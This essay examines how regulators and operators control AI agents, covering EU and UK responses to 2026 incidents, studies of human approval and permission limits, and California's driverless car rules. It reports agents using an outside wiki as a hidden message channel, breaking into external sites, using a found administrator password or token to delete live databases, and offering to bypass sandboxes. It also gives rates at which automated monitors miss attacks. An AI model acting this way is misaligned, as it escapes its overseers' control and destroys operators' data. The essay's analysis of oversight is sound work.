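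More cases soon came to light. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used an outside wiki as a message board. On 11 September, researchers described a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a site that distributes software.

### The EU's response

On 31 July, Commission officials said that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They could do little else, because the AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August. From then on, it could demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

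Persuasion without these powers had been slow. According to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed to share its Mythos model with the EU only in June, after months of requests.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Drawing on experience representing model providers, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until August. According to MLex, the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, so the evaluation unit had about one person for each company. The Office called them "simple" requests, but a company can be fined just for giving a misleading answer. The Commission didn't say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

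In early September, the Commission confirmed it had received an incident report about the wiki. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said there had been "many losses of control recently", according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). He wouldn't say when the report had arrived. The timing matters because providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about this one for weeks before the company confirmed it.

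On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen thinks this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing one advanced model from each company.

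OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report. On 12 October, 83 days after OpenAI's announcement, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that the Commission was demanding answers from both.

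The Office's requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which is in effect a question about binding technical limits. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has also asked the two companies how many incidents there were, where the EU was affected and what they have changed since. It also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

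Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, describes a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By 6 December, 138 days after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission had not fined OpenAI or Anthropic or ordered either to change anything.

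### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

It isn't clear that the Commission can penalise anyone for these incidents. The AI Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market or in service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the legislators didn't explain what happens when a model leaves a contained test and starts affecting real systems.

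The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He thinks the law would need updating if the exemption covered such cases, because a model can be dangerous before its developer releases it.

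Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, argues that the exemption can't create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent is operating in the real world. This seems the more sensible reading, since an unreleased agent can do as much harm to the people whose systems it attacks as a released one. But a company facing a fine of up to 3% of its turnover would have a strong reason to argue the opposite in court, and the case could take years.

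Stanciuc reports that the Commission could also take the narrower approach of treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. The Commission would then have to show that the company had prepared badly, whatever the model's legal status.

Even if the Act does apply, sources disagree about what the AI Office can do. Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, told MLex that it could not restrict models from the European market and that fines were its strongest power. This conflicts with Regnier's statement and with Article 93 of the Act, which Cornelißen lists as allowing the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Scannell also said that a model the Commission has taken off the European market may still be available on the internet, and this point is harder to answer.

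### Britain's enquiries

The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, announced on 8 October that it had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of AI agents. According to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026), the ICO was concerned about reports that agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels and reached external systems such as Hugging Face.

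Neely stresses that these were enquiries, not penalties, and that the ICO had found nobody in breach. The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence on agents, which will inform guidance and a statutory code. The four regulators issued their joint statement on personal agents later in October.

The ICO's authority depends on whether an incident involves personal data, so the ICO can largely avoid the argument over whether an unreleased model is "on the market". But it would have little to enforce if an agent wrecked a system that contained no personal data.

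The ICO's earlier work with AI developers shows how long persuasion can take. After two years of scrutiny, ten developers had changed how they handled personal data, or promised to. The ICO had paused its work with an eleventh, Elon Musk's xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

Persuading ten out of eleven companies is a good result, although some of the changes were modest and much easier than making an agent safe. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*, Anthropic updated a privacy policy to explain why it uses people's data, and Apple said it would update its documents.

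### Where the responses fall on the pyramid

None of the official responses to the summer's incidents has gone beyond the lower levels of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Level |
|---|---|---|
| **31 July** | Commission officials say they are talking to OpenAI and Anthropic | Persuasion |
| **24 August** | AI Office sends formal questions to more than 30 companies | Persuasion, with possible fines for misleading answers |
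| **11 September** | Commission spokesman mentions recalls | Public warning |
| **8 October** | ICO announces its enquiries | Persuasion |
| **By mid-October** | AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions | Between persuasion and a warning |
| **4 December** | Bloomberg reports that formal EU investigations are coming | Warning, if the report is correct |
| **Not used by 6 December** | Orders, fines, restrictions and recalls | Upper levels |

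The levels are approximate, because a request for information gathers evidence and is not really a sanction. Officials also need evidence before they can fairly punish anyone. The EU moved from talks to formal questions after the voluntary documents proved inadequate, which is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

The 138 days also don't prove that regulators allowed more harm. The two companies already knew about the July incidents and could change their tests without an order, and the RubyGems attack took place in May, before the AI Office could have enforced anything. But even with famous companies, voluntary disclosures and worldwide publicity, the AI Office took nearly three months to ask formal questions about particular incidents. It would probably take longer with an obscure operator that hadn't noticed its agent misbehaving.

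Some campaigners want regulators to escalate faster. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to follow up the requests with the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what companies tell it.

Political pressure may slow escalation. According to The Next Web, Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore cost European exporters far more than it costs the company.

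The AI Office also supervises only some agents. According to the European Commission, it covers AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce the rules for most others. If a small software company's agent misbehaves because of a flaw in another company's model, a national authority may have to persuade the software company while the AI Office questions the model's provider.

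### How much harm a delay allows

Whether three months is too slow depends on how much damage an agent can do in that time. A simple model gives a rough idea:

**expected harms = actions per hour × share of actions that are harmful × hours before a control takes effect**

If a faulty update makes one in every 100,000 of an agent's actions harmful, and the agent takes 1,000 actions an hour, it will cause one harm every 100 hours on average. These numbers are invented, and real rates will vary widely between agents.

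| Time before a control takes effect | Expected harms |
|---|---|
| **1 hour** | 0.01 |
| **1 day** | 0.24 |
| **90 days** | 21.6 |
| **7 months** | about 50 |

A 90-day delay allows about 22 harms on average, while a cut-off that stops the agent within an hour of the update allows 0.01, or about a 1% chance of any harm. If 1,000 operators run the same faulty agent, the totals are about 21,600 harms with the 90-day delay and 10 with the one-hour cut-off.

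The cut-off has to react to something other than the harm itself, such as an unusual pattern of requests. If it reacts only to a harmful action and then takes an hour to stop the agent, the first harm always gets through, and an average of 1.01 harms occur. A limit that blocks the harmful action would stop the first harm too. The model also depends on harm arriving at a steady rate. Knight Capital's router did its damage in 45 minutes, so a one-hour cut-off would have been too late.

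Suppose that, of the 90 days, the operator and the regulator take 60 to notice the problem, 29 to discuss it and one to change the agent's permissions. Halving the discussion time would prevent about 3.5 harms, while noticing the problem within a day would prevent about 14. The channels the AI Office has set up for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models might therefore reduce harm more than faster negotiations would.

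Automatic limits have costs too. Suppose an automatic check catches every harmful action but also wrongly stops one in 1,000 harmless ones. Over 90 days, the agent takes 2.16 million actions, so the check stops about 2,160 harmless actions to prevent 22 harmful ones. If each false stop costs £5 in employee time, the total is about £10,800, and the check is worth having only if the average harmful action would cost more than about £500.

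Automatic limits are most useful when an agent acts quickly, its mistakes are serious and hard to reverse, and software can recognise them. A check that stops an agent from deleting a patient record that nobody can restore is clearly worthwhile, but correcting wrong £20 refunds later would be cheaper than preventing them.

If any of these conditions is missing, a slower response may be good enough. For example, an agent that sends ten letters a day and makes a harmful mistake in one of every 10,000 causes an average of 0.09 harms in 90 days, so a regulator has plenty of time for a friendly conversation.

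A recruitment agent that marks down older applicants may do a lot of damage in 90 days without triggering an automatic limit, because no single rejection looks wrong. Somebody has to compare many decisions and ask the employer to explain them. That investigation could take months, but an automatic cut-off wouldn't replace it.

### Emergency powers

Supporters of responsive regulation can reply that Gunningham and Sinclair's exception for imminent disasters lets regulators skip steps. Article 93 of the AI Act already provides a power of this kind, and several of the American bills would create one.

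Governments can act quickly. Cornelißen cites the American blocks in June on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as an example of how suddenly a model can become unavailable in Europe. The EU's procedure would probably be slower, because the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the provider before it issues an order. The provider can offer commitments during the dialogue, which the Commission can then make binding.

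An emergency power shortens the response to a problem but not the time it takes to notice it. In the example above, an order that replaced the 29 days of discussion with a single day would reduce the total delay from 90 days to 62, and the expected harms from about 22 to 15. The reduction is less than a third because nobody noticed the problem for the first 60 days. If someone had noticed it within a day, the same order would have cut the total delay to three days and the expected harms to 0.7. Emergency powers therefore suit conspicuous failures, such as an agent that takes a website down, much better than hidden ones.

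A recall would also disrupt every business that uses the model. There may be thousands of them, and most of their agents may be working properly. A regulator that could stop one company's faulty agent only through a recall would therefore hesitate, and providers would know it. Cornelißen advises developers to build products that can easily switch to another model. If many did, a recall would do less damage, and the threat of one would be more credible.

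A recall would have been little use against the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the models had not been released. Someone had to stop the agents inside OpenAI's test environment, and no regulator was in a position to do that.

The Commission could use a narrower order more readily than a recall. Article 93 lets it restrict how a provider makes a model available, and Cornelißen notes that this might mean removing a particular feature in the EU. If a flaw made agents send confidential files to strangers, the Commission might order the provider to switch off the agents' email tool until it had fixed the flaw. This could protect every customer within hours if the tool runs on the provider's servers. But if operators run the tool themselves, each would have to switch it off, and a regulator may not know who they all are.

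## Do approval steps and technical limits work in practice?

Regulators took months to respond to the incidents of 2026, so when an agent goes wrong, its operator has to rely on the controls already in place. The most common are approval steps and restricted permissions, and researchers tested both that year. People who approved actions one at a time missed most of the dangerous ones. Restricting permissions worked well when it removed the harmful operation, but made little difference when the agent could do the same damage with other operations.

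### Why reviewers miss things

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal too readily, even when there is evidence that it is wrong. Alert fatigue sets in when people get so many warnings, most of them harmless, that they stop reading them. It can affect even a reviewer who distrusts the agent, if they have 200 requests to clear in a morning. Sending fewer requests helps with fatigue but does little about automation bias, which can affect someone who reviews only one proposal a week.

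*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of two guards for the same coding agent. One asks a person to approve five actions, and the other hundreds. By the three-hundredth request, the person is clicking "approve" out of habit, and a malicious action goes through. Adding approval steps can therefore make an agent less safe.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked for approval. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and answer permission requests. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

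An automated check, in which an AI model judges each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught six of the 116 commands it allowed, so using both would have blocked 943 and let 110 through.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default for most subscribers to Claude Code, its coding agent. The testers also weren't working on their own projects. Someone whose own database was at stake would probably do better than 13.6%, but the study can't show by how much.

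A dangerous command is visible in the request, but subtle mistakes are harder to catch. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, in which 12 employees of a large technology firm supervised a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and the person and the agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts.

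The researchers then designed a clearer display and tested it on another 12 people, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old display. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent and were also often highly confident while missing hidden defects. Both studies are small, but they suggest that a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that the work is right.

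People may be better at judging plans than individual actions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar step, but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This gap doesn't prove that they review plans more carefully, since most of the individual commands are probably safe and people can reject a plan because they dislike the design. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 48 people, gives the idea some support. Agents took fewer problematic actions when people supervised them through plans, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were under way.

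### How people use approvals at work

Many users turn approvals off as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupt more, stopping Claude in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow or doing too much (17%), so interruptions are weak evidence of how often users stop serious harm.

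By June, 62% of users had told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, or had used a mode that skips permission checks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. A tool that learned from past approvals could therefore treat those given out of fatigue as genuine consent.

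Agents that businesses build on Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where a reviewer would have many more steps to follow. Across all tasks, 80% of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic can't see everything its customers do with the agents' output.

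### Deciding in advance

Operators could reduce the number of approval requests by asking people to set rules beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

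| Who decides | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **The person, for every action** | 18.0 | 60% |
| **An AI model, which refers doubtful actions to the person** | 10.0 | 54% |
| **Rules the person set in advance** | 10.9 | 40% |

The rules did worst because most of them left the decision for later. People could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about.

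The AI model referred all seven unrequested actions to the person, but people still approved 46% of them, so a model better at choosing which actions to refer would not have helped. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since a user may welcome a call to the airport to confirm a flight even without having asked for one. The study lasted about 11 minutes, put nobody's money at risk and did not assign everyone in the rules group at random, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

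### Seventeen hours of reviewing

Suppose an operator's agents make 2,000 requests a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each. The reviews would take almost 17 hours a day, which is more than two people can do in eight-hour days, even without breaks. If two of each day's requests are dangerous and the reviewers catch 5% of such requests, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, they will stop one dangerous action every ten days on average, after about 167 hours of review.

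The operator could run agents in a sandbox, as GovTech does, and require approval only for actions that reach outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%. The same cut here would leave 320 requests, or 2 hours 40 minutes of work. If only irreversible actions needed approval, and these made up 0.8% of the total, a reviewer could spend ten minutes on each of the 16 requests in the same time.

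This is a much better use of a reviewer, but it depends on the software identifying which actions are irreversible, because nobody will review the ones it misses. Sending reviewers fewer requests may not be enough. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much reason to be tired.

The automated check saves more time, but it relies on a model's judgement, which can be wrong. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the check at first missed 12% of attacks designed to defeat it, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier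 work.

Users also have little say in how such checks work. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that users' only alternative to approving actions themselves was often an automated reviewer.

### Limits that need no attention

If an agent lacks permission for an action, the system blocks its three-hundredth request as reliably as its first. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) measured how much harm permissions prevent. They ran 9,468 trials in which small AI models worked on nine database systems. Many of the tasks contained a hazard, such as test data that the agent could confuse with live data.

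In some trials the agent had the system's default account, which usually had full control. In others it had a restricted account, based mostly on the database makers' security advice. The restricted account could generally change or delete individual records but not delete whole tables or wipe the database. The table shows how often agents permanently destroyed original records in four of the systems.

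| Database system | Default account | Restricted account |
|---|---|---|
| **Valkey** | 11.1% | 0% |
| **Kafka** | 3.2% | 0% |
| **MySQL** | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| **PostgreSQL** | 4.9% | 4.9% |

On Valkey and Kafka, the restricted account blocked the operations that had caused nearly all the losses. On MySQL and PostgreSQL, most losses came from deleting individual records, which the account still allowed. To prevent a particular kind of damage, an operator therefore has to withhold every operation that can cause it, and requiring "least privilege" on a checklist doesn't guarantee that.

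Under the restrictions, success on ordinary tasks fell by at most nine percentage points, and even that drop could have been due to chance. On three systems, though, the models did so badly even without the restrictions that Kaya and colleagues could not have detected a drop. The restricted account also blocked some legitimate jobs by design, such as adding a required field to a table. Larger commercial models might have different error rates. The researchers also chose the measure in the table after seeing their first results.

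Separate credentials help only if the agent can't find more powerful ones. In 106 trials, an agent with a restricted account came across an administrator's password that the researchers had left in the database, and it used the password in 24 of them. In April 2026, a coding agent at a company called PocketOS found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database and the backups stored beside it. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own copies.

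In February 2026, an agent deleted the database and automatic snapshots of the website DataTalks.Club, which recovered its data from backups the agent could not reach. When Kaya and colleagues applied a fixed set of mistakes to four systems, the makers' minimum backup procedure restored every protected record. The researchers had made the backups just before the mistakes, so the test does not show how much recent data a real company would lose.

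Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 40% of the cases where the report made clear whether the damage could be repaired, it could not be fully repaired. Overwriting files accounted for 44% of the harm, deletion for 39% and leaked secrets for 17%. Read-only access would have prevented the overwriting and deletion but not the leaks, and it would also have stopped the agents from writing code. Public reports are mostly complaints, so these shares may not apply to ordinary use.

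Sandboxes have drawbacks too. In 41 of the reports, the sandbox was a poor fit for the work. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate tests and builds, and the agent then offered to run the failed command outside the sandbox. Users who kept seeing this offer tended to turn the sandbox off altogether.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that avoids some of this conflict. It holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them, and it lets the agent see and undo what a command has done. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without the file system, and interrupted the user less. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. This is promising for files, but the system can't undo the leak of a password that has already left the computer.

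None of these studies tested spending caps. The most an agent can lose under a cap is easy to calculate, but how much the cap disrupts legitimate work depends on how many legitimate payments exceed it. An operator can estimate this from its past payments. If 3 in 1,000 were over £500, a £500 cap on single payments would send very few to a person for approval, while a £50 cap might stop half the company's orders.

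### One rule for attackers and defenders

Providers also limit what anyone can do with their models, whatever the purpose. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that, after the break-in that month, the company first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the systems could not distinguish investigators from attackers.

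Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the company's systems. The restriction delayed the investigation somewhat but didn't stop it. A hospital without spare computing power or AI engineers might have been unable to do the analysis.

Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, and one case can't show how many attacks the same systems prevent. The company recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

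### Measured results and expert judgement

The technical control with the best evidence is removing operations the agent doesn't need, followed by keeping backups where the agent can't reach them. Controlled tests support both, and backups have also allowed recovery in real incidents. There is a lot of evidence for automated checks, but most of it comes from a company that sells one. There is also good evidence that asking people to approve many actions in a row works badly.

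The advice to ask people only about high-stakes or irreversible actions rests mostly on expert judgement. IMDA recommends it, partly because it considers continuous oversight impractical at scale. Anthropic also tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though testers in its own study missed most of the dangerous commands. The advice is consistent with that result if people pay more attention to rare, important requests, but the study didn't test whether they do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI is either high-level theory or based on artificial checking tasks, so there is little evidence from real workplaces.

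Dayos's three tiers, checks that consider an agent's earlier steps, and the level of a spending cap also depend on expert judgement. Training reviewers might help, but Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that, besides knowledge, they need to be able to see what the agent is doing and have enough control to intervene in time. An employee who can only approve or reject a one-line command can see and control very little, even with good training.

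## What should tighten or loosen a control

A control that suits an agent at launch may be too strict or too loose a few months later. GovTech, for example, loosened its approval rules during its rollout. The four views differ on what should justify such a change. Supporters of responsive regulation would base it on how the company behaves, supporters of fixed tiers on what the agent is for, and people who trust operators' judgement on how reliable the agent has proved. Supporters of binding limits want those limits in place from the start, so for them the main reason to tighten controls further is an incident.

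| Trigger | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **The company's conduct** | Stalling, ignored warnings, concealment | A helpful company whose agent is dangerous anyway |
| **The risk of the use** | Uses where a mistake would be serious, before anyone is harmed | A new tool that leaves the agent's purpose unchanged |
| **The agent's measured reliability** | Frequent errors, and improvement over time | Rare disasters, new kinds of attack, and conditions that haven't come up yet |
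| **An incident** | Faults that nobody predicted | Harm that nobody notices |

A regulator can use all four, but they shouldn't all affect the same control. Bad conduct is a reason to put more pressure on the company, through inspections or fines. Poor reliability is a reason to reduce what the agent can do. If a cooperative company's agent keeps overpaying suppliers, its spending cap should come down that day, and a fine would add little. An obstructive company with a dependable agent needs more inspections but not necessarily a lower cap. If a company hides evidence, however, that is also a reason to restrict its agent, because nobody can then trust the record used to justify the agent's permissions.

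### Suitable, necessary and not excessive

Courts in the EU and many other places test whether a measure is proportionate by asking three questions. Suppose an online shop's agent sometimes orders the wrong stock, and a regulator wants an employee to approve every order.

1. **Is the measure suitable?** It has to be capable of achieving its aim. If the employee gets 300 requests a day and clicks through them, approval may not be.
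2. **Is it necessary?** It fails if a milder measure would work equally well. A £500 cap on each order might prevent the same losses.
3. **Is it excessive?** Even if nothing milder would work, the benefit has to justify the burden. Spending £60,000 a year on approvals to prevent £5,000 of losses would not.

The words "equally well" allow the regulator to reject a milder measure that is slightly less effective. Courts also tend to defer to lawmakers on technical matters. In a 1990 case about a ban on hormones in livestock farming, the EU's Court of Justice said it would overturn such a law only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". Officials therefore can't use the test to decide whether a cap should be £50 or £80, but they do have to explain why they rejected the milder options. A restriction also needs a review date, because it may no longer be necessary once the company has fixed the fault.

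Penalties raise further questions, and Britain has a separate set of principles for them. In September 2005, after the Hampton Report, ministers asked the law professor Richard Macrory to review how regulators punish businesses. Brightmine's *Sanctioning change* says that they wanted him to consider deterrence, alternatives to prosecution and how to take away the profit from breaking the rules. He found that regulators relied too heavily on criminal prosecution and that courts' penalties often failed to deter companies or to reflect what they had gained, according to Caithness Business' *Penalties Review* (2006). Macrory (2006), in *Regulatory Justice*, proposed that a penalty should:

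- aim to change the offender's behaviour
- remove any financial gain from the breach
- suit the particular offender and problem
- be proportionate to the offence and the harm
- repair the harm where appropriate
- deter future breaches

These principles can conflict. If a company saves £100,000 by skipping its tests and causes £1,000 of harm, a penalty that removes the gain is a hundred times larger than the harm. The principles also cover only penalties. A regulator that lowers an agent's spending cap to protect customers isn't punishing anyone, so it shouldn't have to prove that the company did something wrong.

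### Driverless cars in California

California already both tightens and loosens its controls on driverless cars, which, like AI agents, choose their own actions where a mistake can hurt strangers. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits in stages. A company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy them. Under updated rules announced on 28 April in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must now complete 50,000 miles of testing at each stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. A California State Assembly paper counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver and six with permits to test without one. Only three had ever received a permit to deploy cars without a human driver.

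The required test mileage is too low to show that a car is safe enough. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles of driving, about 2,000 times the distance a company must test at each stage. The DMV therefore also requires a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle and the way the company runs it are safe.

A California permit to deploy self-driving cars covers only particular conditions. The deployment rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* require a company to apply again before its cars use a new type of road, enter a new area, run at different hours or go more than 15 miles per hour faster than their permit allows. Most companies must first drive another 25,000 test miles. Applications to expand can succeed. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026), which regulates the passenger service, approved a larger service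 area and a new vehicle for the robotaxi company Waymo in August, about six and a half months after Waymo applied. The EU AI Act has no equivalent requirement for an invoice agent that gains the power to make payments.

The California DMV has also changed how it measures reliability. Companies used to report each time a car left autonomous mode, called a "disengagement". The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that this count included routine and precautionary interventions and was a poor measure of safety, so companies now report failures of the driving system instead. Counting how often users reject an agent's proposals would have the same flaw, because a high count might only mean that the users are careful.

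#### Cruise in 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran her over and stopped. According to the US Department of Justice, the car didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment 22 days after the crash. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives both the cars' performance and the company's misrepresentation as grounds. The DMV said in its suspension order that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover maneuver at a meeting the day after the crash. The suspension had no end date, but Cruise could still test with a safety driver, which in effect returned it to the first stage.

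A law firm that investigated the incident for Cruise blamed poor leadership and bad judgement and found no intent to deceive regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to the federal road safety regulator and reached a deferred prosecution agreement. It also agreed to pay $112,500 in California, or $7,500 for each day it withheld the video, according to The Drive's *GM’s Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*. That is a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing its permits was far more serious.

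#### Waymo in 2026

The April 2026 rules let the DMV impose narrower restrictions. It can reduce a company's fleet, limit the area, roads, weather or hours in which the cars operate, or require a person in each car. It normally gives 30 days' notice, and a company that asks within ten days can have a hearing before the restriction starts.

The DMV can act immediately if there is an imminent hazard or if the company has misrepresented safety information. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. The hearing officer is the DMV's director or a staff member the director appoints, so the company's first appeal is to the body that made the decision. The rules set no expiry date for restrictions, but the DMV must lift one when it is satisfied that the company has addressed the problem.

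*Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled its software after 13 incidents in construction zones in April and May, and kept its cars off freeways until it had an update. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that freeway rides resumed later in the year. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

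On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the cars can still use ordinary streets, and that Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents. Waymo can continue testing on California freeways with a specialist in the car. To resume driverless freeway trips there, it must show that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo also restricted freeway driving in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

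The DMV acted within six days, before anyone was injured, and barred the cars only from the type of road where they were failing. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that is true, the restriction could still be right, because an average over millions of miles is weak evidence of how safely the cars drive in construction zones. The failed repair is a good reason for someone other than the company to decide when to lift a restriction.

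California's system would be harder to apply to AI agents. The DMV supervises a few dozen companies, each of which controls its own fleet, while a regulator of agents might have to supervise thousands of operators who change their agents' tools every month.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 purchases without an error. If its true error rate is *p* and the purchases are independent, the probability of such a run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. At an error rate of 0.1%, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%, and at higher rates it is lower. The record therefore supports, at 95% confidence, an error rate below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free purchases is a quick way to get the same answer.

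That may not be good enough. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% that makes a million purchases a year will get about 1,000 of them wrong. Supporting a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean transactions. A test of 3,000 also fails some good agents and passes some bad ones:

| True error rate | Chance of 3,000 purchases without an error |
|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 5% |
| **0.05%** | 22% |
| **0.01%** | 74% |
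| **0.001%** | 97% |

About a quarter of agents that make only one error in 10,000 purchases would fail the test. A company whose agent makes one error in 1,000 could keep retaking the test until it passed by chance. With eight attempts a year, it would have about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once, so a regulator has to limit the number of attempts.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every error. If checkers notice only half, 3,000 purchases with no reported errors support an error rate below about 0.2%. If they notice 14%, roughly the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, the limit rises to about 0.7%. Customers who approve payments out of habit are therefore poor judges of whether an agent deserves more freedom. The error count should also include bad purchases that the agent proposed and the customer rejected. Otherwise, it measures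 how the agent performs with the customer checking, and those checks will end when the control is loosened.
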